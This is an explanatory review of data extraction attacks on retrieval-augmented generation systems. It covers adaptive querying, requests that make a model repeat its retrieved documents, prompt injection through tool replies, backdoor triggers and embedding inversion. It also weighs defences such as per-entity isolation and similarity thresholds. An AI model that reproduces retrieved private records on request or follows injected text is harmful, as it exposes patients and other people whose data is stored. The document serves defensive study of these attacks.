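# Data extraction attacks on retrieval-augmented generation and how far per-entity data isolation limits them

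## How private documents reach the answers of a retrieval-augmented system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from an external datastore when a user asks a question, and a language model answers from them. The datastore may hold anything from encyclopedia articles to patient records. Builders use RAG because a language model on its own has no information from after its training or from an organisation's internal files, and because adding documents to a datastore costs less than retraining the model. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists hospitals, companies and government departments among those that connect commercial models to private data in this way.

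The model may repeat anything the software gives it to the person asking. An extraction attack exploits this with a series of queries meant to make the system reveal the contents of its datastore. One family of defences divides the datastore into compartments. Under per-entity isolation, each entity (a person, client, patient or organisation) has its own compartment, which only authorised users' queries can search. Another defence is to store only short labels computed from the documents instead of the documents themselves.

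### From a stored note to an answer

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant that answers patients' questions from its files, which hold notes on three patients, Adler, Brandt and Costa. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher et al., 2026), a systematic review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides such a system's work into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cleans the notes and splits them into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. In this example, each patient's file yields two chunks, for a total of six. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The three embedding models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) produce 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers per text.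 The system stores the embeddings in a vector database, which is built to quickly find the ones closest to a given embedding.

Now Adler, who takes the diabetes drug metformin, asks whether it can harm the kidneys. The same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers *q*, and the database compares *q* with the embedding *d* of each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

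The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The database returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores, where *k* is a number the builder sets. With *k* = 2 and some invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Rank | Chunk | Patient | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metformin stopped after kidney function fell | Brandt | 0.83 |
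| 2 | Metformin dose raised in March | Adler | 0.74 |
| 3 | Kidney function checked before a scan | Costa | 0.69 |
| 4 | Blood tests normal, kidney values included | Adler | 0.66 |
| 5 | Knee pain after a fall | Brandt | 0.21 |
| 6 | Hay fever, prescribed a nasal spray | Costa | 0.18 |

In the generation stage, software combines the top two chunks, the operator's standing instructions and Adler's question into one prompt, and the model writes an answer from it. The answer may well explain that metformin can be a problem for people with weak kidneys, and it may also mention that a patient called Brandt had to stop taking the drug.

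Adler asked an honest question and every component worked as designed. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia et al., 2025) describes a similar accident, in which someone asks a medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy and gets identifiable details of a particular patient. This can happen because the formula above includes the question and the chunk but not the user. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) explains that retrieval software in general ranks documents by relevance, whether it compares meanings, keywords or both, and that relevance scores don't include permission to read a document. In a shared datastore, where any user's query can retrieve any entity's documents, the system returns another patient's note if it matches the question best.

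Instructing the model to withhold other patients' details applies the restriction too late, because Brandt's note is already in the prompt by then. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak any context it receives, and conclude that the software must separate the data before it assembles the prompt. Under their rule, a chunk can enter the prompt only if it matches the question and a policy permits this user to read it.

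### Who might be reading

Most studies of extraction assume an attacker who can only send queries and read answers. He and colleagues specify that this attacker does not know which language model the system runs on, what its standing instructions are, how the retriever works or what the documents contain. The attacker may type anything, but cannot add documents to the datastore or alter any component. The assumption is a sensible default, even though the attacker has so little knowledge and access, because every patient with a login at the clinic fits this description.

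Some outsiders already know part of the system's data. Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by whether they have such knowledge and whether they can see inside the system. A neighbour who knows that Brandt attends the clinic has no more access than Adler, but can ask much more targeted questions.

In Arzanipour and colleagues' scheme, an insider has full or partial access to the retriever, the stored embeddings or the language model. Ordinary staff access can also be a problem. Bodea and colleagues note that many organisations may let staff open every stored document, whether or not they work in a technical role. Rules about whose query may search which compartment do little against someone who can open the database directly. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge this limit in their own design, whose guarantees do not cover an operator with access to the infrastructure or an attacker who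 has taken over the server.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, model the company that hosts the vector database as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it runs the service correctly but reads what it stores. Anyone who breaks into the host can read the same data. If the clinic keeps the text of its notes elsewhere and uploads only embeddings, the host stores only numbers, but these are not necessarily safe.

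Embeddings are not especially safe. Elaasar and Lopes trained models to turn embeddings back into text, and with one of OpenAI's commercial embedding models they recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. The attacker in their setting needs only the embeddings and the ability to call the same embedding model. Their texts were 60 to 80 characters long and included no clinical notes, so the figure is little guide to how much of Brandt's file an attacker could recover. The result is still a good reason to guard a note's embedding about as carefully as the note.

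A malicious tool is harder to classify, because it needs no account at the clinic and no access to the database. Many newer systems are agents, in which the language model can call outside tools, such as a web search or a booking service, and keeps a long-term memory of each user that it searches in the same way as documents. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who offers a useful tool and later changes what its server returns. When Brandt asks the agent to book an appointment, the agent may include remembered health details in its request to the tool. The tool's reply may also contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction.

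A malicious patient has to get from one compartment into another. The tool doesn't, because it runs inside Brandt's own session, where the system has correctly opened Brandt's compartment. However, the tool can act only when a user calls it, while a patient can keep typing questions.

### What counts as a leak

The plainest leak is verbatim text. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a sensitive passage *s* from the datastore that appears inside the answer *y*, written *s* ⊆ *y*. Taken literally, the definition misses an answer in which the model has copied a whole note and corrected one spelling mistake. He and colleagues therefore allow some slack and count a document *d* as extracted from a response *r* when

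dist(*d*, φ(*r*)) ≤ τ

Here φ extracts the relevant part of the response, τ is a threshold, and the distance can be, for instance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other.

A model can also leak a document by paraphrasing it. If the assistant tells Adler that another patient had to stop taking the drug because his kidneys were failing, it reveals the medical fact in Brandt's note while repeating almost none of the wording. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) scores answers for both shared wording and similar meaning, because a wording score can miss a paraphrase and a meaning score can miss direct copying. A publisher worried about copyright will care more about the wording, but for a clinic a faithful paraphrase is nearly as bad as a quotation. Meaning scores need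 careful interpretation, since the notes of two different diabetics may be very similar without either revealing the other's contents.

Membership inference reveals whether a given document is in the datastore but recovers none of its text. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game in which a coin toss decides whether a document comes from inside or outside the datastore, and the attacker sends a query, reads the answer and guesses which. The system protects membership if no attacker with realistic computing power can beat even odds by more than a negligible margin. If the clinic treats only addiction, confirming that Brandt's file is in the datastore reveals that Brandt was treated for addiction. The damage is limited because, as He and colleagues point out, the attacker must already have a candidate document to ask about and learns nothing about any others.

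For leaks of text or content, it also matters how much of the datastore the attacker has reached (coverage) and how closely each recovered passage resembles the original (fidelity). Either can be high while the other is low. An attacker might get a vague summary of every note in the clinic, or one note word for word and nothing else. He et al. attribute this to two separate obstacles, getting the retriever to fetch chunks it has not returned before and then getting the model to reproduce them.

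Published percentages are easy to misread because their denominators differ. Qi and colleagues' retrieval score is the number of distinct target chunks the attack fetched, divided by the number of chunks the retriever returned over all queries, including repeats. If an attacker sends ten queries to the clinic's assistant, the retriever returns two chunks each time, and five of the six chunks appear at least once, then coverage is 5/6, or 83%, while the retrieval score is 5/20, or 25%. Qi and colleagues also report an attack success rate, which is the share of queries that drew an informative answer while the retriever returned at least one target chunk. None of the three figures measures how closely the answers reproduced the chunks.

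### Keeping one patient's data from another's questions

The most thorough separation gives each entity its own index, the structure that the database searches. The system then searches only Adler's two chunks to answer Adler's question, so Brandt's note is not among the candidates. *Succeeding at Scale* (2026) describes an enterprise search system that does this for its tenants, the customers or business units that share the system. Each tenant has its own documents and index, and the tenants share only the embedding model. Separate indexes cost money and take work to maintain. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* advises against a store per tenant where there are many small tenants, as in consumer services, and a clinic that treats each patient as an entity is in a rather similar position.

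The alternative is to keep one index and add an authorisation filter, a rule outside the language model that removes documents the user is not allowed to see before any text reaches the model. Each chunk has a label naming its owner. If the database applies the filter during the search, it considers only Adler's chunks for the two places and returns both. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can do this, because the results stay complete as the collection grows.

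A filter applied after the search protects Brandt's data equally well but gives worse answers. The database picks its top two from all six chunks, the filter removes Brandt's, and the model receives only the line about Adler's dose. Adler's normal kidney values, the most useful information in the file for this question, rank fourth, so the database doesn't return them.

The usual fix is to fetch more chunks than the model needs. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many more using an inflation factor, which is the number of items in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. For Adler the factor is 6/2 = 3, so the search must return six chunks, the entire store, instead of two. With 5,000 patients and two chunks each, the factor is 5,000, and the database goes through 10,000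 chunks to find two.

Separate indexes have the opposite fault when people share documents. In Han and colleagues' example of a hospital, physicians may read clinical notes and administrators billing records; if each role gets its own index, a document that several roles may read needs a copy in each. Compromises exist. *HONEYBEE* (2025) divides the data into partitions that follow the roles, and reports searches up to six times faster than filtering a shared index afterwards, for 1.4 times the storage. (The slower system relied on row-level security, a feature of the database itself, so a filter can sit inside the database and still act after the index search.)

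These arrangements differ in speed, storage and answer quality. None of them lets Brandt's note reach Adler's prompt as long as the rule is correct and always runs. They probably differ in how much a failure exposes. A query sent to the wrong private index exposes one patient's records, while a query that skips the filter on a shared index can reach every patient's.

The rule also has to specify who may read what, both for patients reading their own files and for staff. In Microsoft's sample rules for healthcare, a professional can access the data of their own patients, and a finance user can access only financial data. A clinical auditor can access the data of all patients, so an auditor's account can read across all of the clinic's compartments.

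### Storing tags instead of notes

Besides using isolation to change who may search, a system can change what there is to find by replacing each document with derived tags, which are short labels or attributes computed from it. Brandt's first chunk might become "diabetes; metformin stopped; kidney function reduced". If the original sentence is nowhere in the datastore, no query can make the model quote it. But these tags still contain what Adler was not supposed to learn, so the protection depends on what the tags leave out. Something like "medication reviewed" would be far safer but far less useful to Brandt's doctor.

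Tags are one of several methods that alter the stored data. Bodea and colleagues list redaction, rewriting and synthetic data among these methods. Qi and colleagues include datastores of triplets, in which software reduces a text to pairs of things and the relation between them, such as "Brandt, stopped, metformin".

In Feng and colleagues' system, a language model writes questions that each document could answer, and the database stores embeddings of those questions instead of embeddings of the document itself. This makes it harder for the hosting company to reconstruct the document. But the system still links each question to the original text and fetches that text for the model, so a patient who types queries can receive the same notes as they could without this method.

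The word "tag" has a second meaning in this field. Arceo and Narsing tag each document with the tenant that owns it, and a filter uses the tag to control who can see the document. An ownership tag is stored with the full text and removes nothing from it. A clinic could use both kinds, replacing the notes with derived tags and adding an ownership tag to each so that one patient's tags aren't retrieved for another patient's questions.

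## Laboratory attacks on shared datastores

Researchers who study extraction attacks usually build their own targets. They load a public dataset into a vector database in place of private records, connect a language model and attack the system through its ordinary interface. Two common choices are the Enron dataset, which contains about 500,000 emails by employees of an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, and HealthcareMagic, which contains 100,000 to 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors, depending on the version. Every experiment in this section uses a shared datastore.

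### Two problems in every query

Every attack has to overcome the two obstacles that He and colleagues identify: getting unseen documents fetched (the retrieval problem) and getting the model to reproduce them (the generation problem). If Adler asks the clinic's assistant about metformin in ten different wordings, the database will probably return the same few diabetes notes each time, and not Costa's hay fever prescription. To get the prescription, Adler would have to ask about something closer to hay fever, but an attacker who has never seen the datastore doesn't know what to ask about.

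The generation problem begins once the right note is in the prompt. The model may summarise the note, use only the part that answers the question, or refuse to repeat it. It may refuse because its developer trained it to be careful with personal data, or because the operator told it to keep the documents confidential.

An attacker can often solve the generation problem once per system, because the model and the operator's instructions rarely change between queries. He and colleagues point out that the attacker can therefore reuse a working request throughout the attack. The retrieval problem gets harder with each success, because fewer unseen documents remain.

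He and colleagues measured both problems. They built datastores of 1,000 entries each from the Enron and HealthcareMagic data. The retriever returned ten entries per query, so 100 queries could have fetched a whole datastore if no entry came back twice. The attacks ran for about 300 queries. An extraction counted as successful only if roughly nine-tenths of the characters matched.

In one test on the medical dialogues, the researchers sent GPT-4o mini random passages of ordinary text with a plain request to repeat the documents. The model refused every time and leaked nothing. The researchers then used software to find a request that the model would follow, and the same kind of random queries recovered 32.5% of the datastore. When they also used earlier answers to choose the queries, they recovered 54.2%. They recovered none of the documents from the same language models without a datastore,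 so the text did not come from memorized training data.

Older attacks did badly when the operator took even a simple precaution. He et al. instructed the models not to disclose the documents, then ran five earlier or adapted attacks on the medical datastore. None recovered anything from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini, and the best result on any model was 17.8%, from the open model DeepSeek-V3. The instruction did little against the new attack, which was designed to address the generation problem and recovered between 34% and 49% from each of the four models tested.

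An attacker who can add examples to the model's training data may be able to get around the generation problem by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model output its retrieved documents whenever a query contains it. A patient with a login cannot influence training, so success rates for backdoors apply to a more powerful attacker than the one in the other experiments here.

### The first experiments

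Two studies from February 2024 showed that the basic attack works. The first, *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used the Enron emails and the HealthcareMagic dialogues as datastores and sent each system 250 queries. Each query combined text for the retriever to match with a request that the model reproduce what the retriever had found. In the untargeted version, where the attacker seeks any data in the datastore, the text to match was a random piece of text from the web. The retriever returned two documents per query.

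With GPT-3.5-turbo as the model, the queries to the Enron datastore fetched 452 different emails, and the answers closely resembled 208 of them. Zeng and colleagues measured resemblance with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and used a threshold of 0.5. They also counted the queries that drew at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) directly from the data, which came to 116 for the emails and 115 for the medical dialogues, or about 46% of the queries in each case. The study's statement that the models leaked at rates near 50% is based on these counts. That rate is the share of queries that worked, and the queries left most of each datastore untouched.

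An attacker who knows what to look for can write more targeted queries. When the queries asked about particular diseases, GPT-3.5-turbo leaked 148 relevant medical dialogues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 leaked 89, and the 13-billion version leaked 41. When the queries sought personal details such as phone numbers from the emails, the 13-billion version leaked the most, with 256 items, compared with 205 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 107 for the 7-billion version.

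The choice of embedding model also affected leakage, but neither E5 nor BGE was safe. E5 led to more verbatim leaks of medical dialogues than BGE (188 against 118) but fewer leaks of emails (31 against 69).

Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval can make it harder for an attacker to extract data that a language model has memorised from its training. They tested this on GPT-Neo, a small model whose public training data includes the Enron emails. Without retrieval, 5,000 prompts extracted 245 email addresses from the training data. With a datastore of medical dialogues or Wikipedia text attached, they extracted two. Part of the drop may come from having more text in the prompt, since 50 tokens of random noise cut the number to 62, but retrieval cut it much further.

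The benefit of retrieval depends on what is in the datastore. When Zeng and colleagues attached a different collection of emails, the number of phone numbers extracted from the training data fell from 27 to 17, but another 65 came out of the datastore, so the total roughly tripled to 82. A clinic that puts patient files in its datastore gains little from reduced leakage of the model's training data if the patient files can still be extracted.

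The second study, *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), concentrated on the generation problem. (The 2026 benchmark whose first author is also called Qi is a separate study.) The datastore held 1,165 Wikipedia articles, all newer than November 1, 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers sent ten open models 230 old quiz-like questions, each with a request to copy the retrieved text, and compared the output with what the retriever had fetched.

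Larger models generally copied better. On a ROUGE-L scale of 0 to 100, the Llama 2 chat models scored 80 at 7 billion parameters, 84 at 13 billion and 90 at 70 billion, and Qwen1.5 with 72 billion reached 99. But SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, scored only 46, far below both 7-billion-parameter models. These scores measure how faithfully the models copied text, not how many of the 1,165 articles the retriever fetched.

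Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to do what users ask, had the largest effect. Qi and colleagues compared four models before and after this training, which raised the score by an average of 66 points. Builders can't easily avoid this weakness, because they choose these models for their ability to follow instructions.

Some ordinary settings also made copying easier. With one 7-billion-parameter model, Qi and colleagues recovered more text when the system retrieved a single long chunk than when it retrieved eight short ones of the same total length. They also recovered more when chunks ended at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length. They attribute this to coherent text being easier for a model to reproduce. A builder might choose longer, cleaner chunks for good reasons and accidentally increase leakage.

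The two studies got different results when they varied the number of chunks fetched per query. Qi and colleagues recovered more text as the number grew from one to eight. Zeng and colleagues raised it from one to four and saw only a small increase in leaked documents, perhaps because the model copied part of one document and skipped the others. Both results can be right, because the first study counted characters and the second counted documents. Fetching fewer chunks is a weak defence. In a study by He and colleagues, which varied the number from 5 to 20, an attacker with just enough queries to fetch the whole datastore once still got about 30% of it. A lower number only made the attacker send more queries.

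### Learning from earlier answers

In the untargeted attacks of 2024, the researchers chose the questions in advance, so twenty answers about diabetes would not change the twenty-first question. Adaptive attacks use each answer to choose the next question. In general terms, the attacker's software tracks which topics appear in the recovered text, sends more questions about topics that still produce new documents, and drops those that produce repeats.

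Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, tested an early version on three assistants, each with a datastore of 1,000 chunks. One used medical dialogues and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The other two used Wikipedia passages and biomedical texts, with smaller models. The attacker needed only free software that runs on a home computer. After 300 attack rounds, the researchers had recovered 56% of the medical datastore, 20% of the Wikipedia passages and 27% of the biomedical texts, again with a ROUGE-L score of 0.5 as the bar. (A round can take several queries, because the software tries again with a different request if the first one fails.)

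Both problems also appear in these results. On the medical assistant, the retriever fetched 56.3% of the chunks and the model leaked 56.2%, so the model leaked nearly everything that reached the prompt. On the Wikipedia assistant, the retriever fetched 34.5% but the model leaked only 20.1%. Better questions would not have recovered the chunks that were fetched but not leaked.

Di Maio and colleagues then let the attack run until it stopped finding anything new. It recovered 96% of the medical datastore, 79% of the Wikipedia passages and 89% of the biomedical texts, but this took 4,305 to 9,805 rounds. On the medical assistant, the attack found almost two new chunks per round in the first 300 rounds, but only about one every ten rounds in the next 4,000.

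Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, tried to waste fewer queries. Their software estimates from the answers how the datastore divides into topics, then picks dissimilar questions on topics it has covered too little. They built systems on HealthcareMagic, the Enron emails and a set of synthetic financial documents, using Llama 2, Qwen2 and ChatGPT-4, and sent each system 250 queries. The retriever returned three chunks per query, so no attack could retrieve more than 750 chunks.

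Across the three datastores and three models, the targeted version of ALDEN extracted between 574 and 711 unique chunks. In the same tests, the attack of Di Maio and colleagues extracted between 385 and 609, and the fixed queries of Zeng and colleagues between 56 and 310. The study also reports totals that include repeats, but these are harder to interpret because they reach 1,714, more than the 750 chunks the retriever could have returned. ALDEN came close to the limit for its number of queries, and a version given the true distribution of topics did only slightly better. These results suggest that an attacker loses little by starting without knowledge of the datastore's contents.

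ALDEN's queries were also much more likely to leak personal details such as email addresses or phone numbers. Between 62% and 99.5% of them leaked at least one, compared with 7% to 38% for Zeng and colleagues' method. Lyu and colleagues put the cost of the attacker's own language model at about two cents for all 250 queries.

All of these attacks ask the model to repeat its documents, a request that a defender can look for. The IKEA attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead asks only questions that an interested user might ask, collects the facts in the answers and uses them to choose further questions. To avoid detection, it gives up recovering the documents' exact wording.

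Wang and colleagues ran 256 queries against each of five datastores, which ranged from 1,270 entries about Pokémon to 5.33 million passages on general topics, using Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3. With Llama and no defences, IKEA's extraction efficiency was between 0.58 and 0.87. The recovered text shared little wording with the original (overlap scores of 0.13 to 0.30) but was fairly close in meaning (0.63 to 0.79). Extraction efficiency, like the retrieval score in the clinic example, is a share of everything the retriever returned, including repeats. The study's statement that IKEA extracts "over 91% of text chunks" should be read with that denominator in mind.

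The defences in this test screened queries for suspicious intentions and keywords and told the model not to disclose its documents. Three earlier attacks, including that of Di Maio and colleagues, recovered nothing, while IKEA's results barely changed. Wang and colleagues also trained a detector on whole sequences of queries. It caught two of the earlier attacks perfectly, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of innocent users, it caught only 24% of IKEA's activity.

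It is less clear what an attacker can do with the extracted data. The researchers built a copy of the Pokémon system from the facts that IKEA had collected in 512 rounds, and it answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Copies built from two earlier attacks scored zero under the same defences. The original system scored 94% in another of the researchers' tests, so the copy was useful but far from a replacement.

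Natural questions make it harder for the attacker to tell which parts of an answer came from the datastore. If the clinic's assistant explains that metformin can be risky for people with weak kidneys, the sentence may come from Brandt's note or from the model's general knowledge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*, address this by putting the same question to an ordinary language model without a datastore. A sentence in the assistant's answer that has no counterpart in the ordinary model's answer probably came from a document. A small neural network makes the final classification from a score of how similar the sentences are.

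The researchers used 30 queries for each of three datastores (HealthcareMagic, the Enron emails and a mixed set of questions on law, finance and health) and tested three models. The method found 91% to 95% of the private sentences in answers from the first two datastores and 77% to 83% in answers from the mixed one. When GPT-4o compared the two answers itself, it found only 60% to 65%.

These percentages cover sentences that the system had already revealed, so they do not measure how much of a datastore an attacker can reach. They also come from a small sample, since 70% of the labelled sentences were used to train the network. Labelling required access to the retrieved documents, which an outside attacker lacks, so a real attacker would probably have to train the network on a system of their own without knowing whether it would work on the target. A defender does have that access, and Chen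 and colleagues used the method to find revealing sentences and have the system rewrite them in more general terms. This cut the number of exposed sentences by more than 65% in their case studies.

### Image datastores

Some newer systems retrieve pictures instead of text. A user might upload an X-ray and get back a similar one, which an image-generating model produces from what the retriever found. In *Walking the Embedding Space* (October 2026), Jica, Verberne and colleagues tested extraction on three such datastores, which held 79,793 radiology images, 10,537 scanned documents and 14,154 pictures from the web. They used the open model Lumina and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Preview as generators.

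Like the text attacks, the attack is broadly adaptive, because each query image draws on pictures the system has already returned. It also hides its request to copy the retrieved picture inside the uploaded image, so filters that read only the user's text would miss it. The researchers did not test the attack against any particular filter.

With 2,500 queries and one image retrieved per query, the attack reached 909 to 999 different radiology images, 923 to 1,043 documents and 631 to 748 web pictures. A version that did not learn from earlier results reached 263, 187 and 354. Progress slowed here too, with the last 500 queries of each run adding a fifth to a third as many new images as the first 500.

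The generators reproduced between 23% and 66% of the images that the retriever had fetched, including up to 611 radiology images, as judged by a measure that looks for matching local features. That measure also finds a match in one or two of every ten unrelated pairs, so the true numbers are probably lower. By a stricter measure, which compares compact fingerprints of the whole image and almost never matches unrelated pairs, Lumina still reproduced 332 radiology images and Gemini reproduced 404.

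### What a high extraction rate means

The share of a datastore that an attack recovers depends heavily on how many documents the datastore holds and how many the attack could fetch, which is the number of queries multiplied by the number of documents retrieved per query. Comparing these two numbers explains much of the spread in the published results.

| Experiment | Documents in the datastore | Most documents the queries could fetch | Share of the datastore |
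|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Enron emails | 500,000 | 500 | 0.04% closely matched |
| Lyu and colleagues, medical dialogues | 200,000 | 750 | 0.3% leaked |
| Jica and colleagues, radiology images | 79,793 | 2,500 | 1.1–1.3% reached |
| Jica and colleagues, scanned documents | 10,537 | 2,500 | 8.8–9.9% reached |
| Wang and colleagues, Pokémon entries | 1,270 | 1,024 | about 49% reached |
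| Di Maio and colleagues, medical, 300 rounds | 1,000 | 1,500 | 56% leaked |
| He and colleagues, medical, simple defence | 1,000 | 3,000 | 34–49% leaked |
| Di Maio and colleagues, medical, full run | 1,000 | 21,525 | 96% leaked |

The first two rows assume that the researchers loaded the whole dataset. The row for Wang and colleagues assumes four documents per query, as in some of their other tests. The fetch limits for Di Maio and colleagues count one query per round, so the real limits may be higher.

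In the table's last row, the attack made enough queries to fetch the entire datastore more than 21 times. Its 96% result shows that an attacker with enough time can extract almost all of a small datastore, but not how much 300 queries would extract from a hospital's archive. Lyu and colleagues' attack looks modest in the table but used its queries far more efficiently.

Suppose the clinic has 5,000 patients with two chunks each, and its assistant retrieves two chunks per question. Copying everything would take at least 5,000 questions, and in practice several times as many. A limit on questions per account would therefore restrict bulk theft, at least until the attacker opened more accounts. It would do little to protect Brandt from a neighbour who wants only Brandt's file and might get it with a few well-aimed questions. Jica and colleagues similarly note that, although their own percentages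 are low, several hundred medical images are a serious disclosure however large the archive is.

The amount of data recovered depends as much on the target system as on the attack. The RAG-Thief attack recovered 42% of the medical datastore in Di Maio and colleagues' 300-round test. In He and colleagues' experiments, on a medical datastore of the same size, it recovered 45% with DeepSeek-V3 as the model and nothing with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the operator added a simple instruction not to disclose documents, RAG-Thief recovered nothing from any of the four models tested. All the target models in these studies are more than a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Ranking the attacks requires testing each on the same datastore and model with the same number of queries, as single-protocol comparisons such as the 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues are designed to do.

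## Benchmarks of attacks and of defences that keep the store shared

The 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues runs six attacks under one protocol, first on unprotected systems and then against four defences that keep the datastore shared. Adler's query can therefore still reach Brandt's note, and the defence tries to block the query, the chunk or the answer. The datastores came from the HealthCareMagic dialogues, the Enron emails, the Pokémon entries and a collection of Harry Potter text.

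Three of the attacks choose their queries at random. The other three adapt to earlier answers: DGEA searches for unexplored regions of the embedding space, CopyBreak (also called RAG-Thief) works outwards from passages it has already recovered, and IKEA asks natural-sounding questions. Every attack except IKEA adds the same explicit request to copy the documents.

### Separate scores for fetching and copying

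The retrieval score in the clinic example was 25%: five distinct chunks out of the twenty that ten queries returned. The benchmark adds a generation score, which measures how closely the answers match the chunks behind them, averaged over everything the retriever returned. Suppose the model copies its two chunks almost perfectly in six answers, with a similarity of 0.9, and refuses in the other four, which count as zero. The generation score is then

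(12 × 0.9 + 8 × 0) / 20 = 0.54, or 54%

A combined score counts the distinct chunks that the attack both fetched and got the model to reproduce closely enough to pass a fixed similarity threshold. If four of the five distinct chunks appear in the six good answers, the combined score is 4/20, or 20%.

The separate retrieval and generation scores show where an attack fails. Without defences, DGEA had the highest retrieval score, at 60.9%, compared with 24.5% for IKEA. The five attacks that openly request copying also had high generation scores, while IKEA mostly drew paraphrases.

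### Four defences against the same attacks

Query blocking uses a second language model to decide whether each incoming query is an extraction attempt. It stopped most queries from the five attacks that openly ask for copies but did almost nothing against IKEA. A classifier that reads only the query cannot distinguish a patient asking about metformin and kidneys from a thief collecting patient records, because both can type the same sentence.

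A system instruction tells the answering model not to reveal raw or private information from the documents. The instruction lowered the generation scores and success rates of most attacks, again with IKEA as the exception.

Summarising did better at this stage. The model must summarise the retrieved text, include no more than the question requires, and return nothing if the text is irrelevant. This lowered the generation scores of all six attacks, by varying amounts. In an additional test, the random-token attack's generation score for shared wording fell from 100 to 4.2 on Vietnamese medical text, but only from 60.7 to 36.1 on Chinese medical text. A summary can still reveal that Brandt stopped taking metformin.

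The fourth defence is a similarity threshold. A chunk must be among the top results and also reach a minimum similarity to the query. Qi and colleagues consider this the strongest of the four. These are the retrieval scores, in percent, averaged over the four datasets:

| Attack | No defence | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Random tokens | 20.3 | 11.2 |
| Random embeddings | 56.9 | 28.7 |
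| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 |

DGEA creates queries whose embeddings are far from those of known documents. These queries often resemble nothing in the datastore, so the chunks they retrieve have low similarity scores and the threshold removes them. IKEA and CopyBreak generate natural sentences about the datastore's subjects, and these get scores similar to those of benign questions.

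A threshold can raise the score without helping the attacker, because the score divides by the number of chunks returned, and a threshold reduces that number. If a threshold in the clinic example removes eight of the twenty returned chunks, including the only copy of one distinct chunk, the attacker reaches four distinct chunks instead of five, but the score rises from 25% to 4/12, or 33%. This probably explains IKEA's higher score. For DGEA, the number of distinct chunks fell even more sharply than the score, because the number of chunks returned fell too. The threshold does not always raise IKEA's retrieval score, which dropped by about two points in the Chinese and Vietnamese tests.

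When Qi and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.5 or 0.7, the retrieval scores of nearly all the attacks fell close to zero. But recall, the share of relevant documents retrieved for legitimate users' questions, also fell heavily between 0.3 and 0.7, so a threshold strict enough to stop most of the attacks also withholds many relevant documents from those users.

If the clinic's system fetched four chunks for Adler's question, it would return Brandt's note (similarity 0.83), Adler's dose (0.74), Costa's kidney check (0.69) and Adler's own kidney values (0.66). A threshold of 0.7 would remove Costa's kidney check and Adler's kidney values but keep Brandt's note. Because Brandt's note is the best match for the question, any threshold that removes it also removes all of Adler's documents.

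The datastore's format also affected the results. Fixed-length chunks leaked the least to attackers, while triplets raised the amount of private information per retrieved token. Rewriting every document in advance lowered the generation scores more than summarising did. Qi and colleagues estimate that this rewriting costs $217 for the medical dialogues and $6,097 for the Enron emails, and takes more than ten days for each.

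### Which parts of a system raise or lower leakage

The benchmark mostly keeps the surrounding system simple. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varied the system as well, using a test framework whose components can each be switched on or off. It ran six attacks with 200 queries each on six main language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and tested eight more models on a smaller scale. The datastores ranged from 3,633 medical documents to 577,401 Enron emails.

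Their most useful result is a simple approximation:

leakage ≈ trigger rate × coverage

The trigger rate is the share of queries that make the model leak at least one chunk. Coverage is the number of different chunks fetched, divided by the maximum number that 200 queries could fetch. Leakage is the number of different chunks leaked, divided by the same maximum.

For example, the attack by Di Maio and colleagues on the Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash had a trigger rate of 100%, coverage of 88.4% and leakage of 88.3%. With DeepSeek-V3, coverage was still 75.4%, but only 12% of the queries triggered a leak. The formula predicts 9% leakage in that case, and the measured figure was 6.8%. The retriever returned its documents with both models, and only the language model's behaviour kept most of them from the attacker with DeepSeek-V3.

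However, DeepSeek-V3 leaked 64.4% on the same emails to RAG-Thief, which words its request differently, so it was not generally safer. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, leaking only 3.3% to RAG-Thief but 83.2% to the attack of Di Maio and colleagues. An operator who chooses a model because it resisted one attack may find that it is vulnerable to another.

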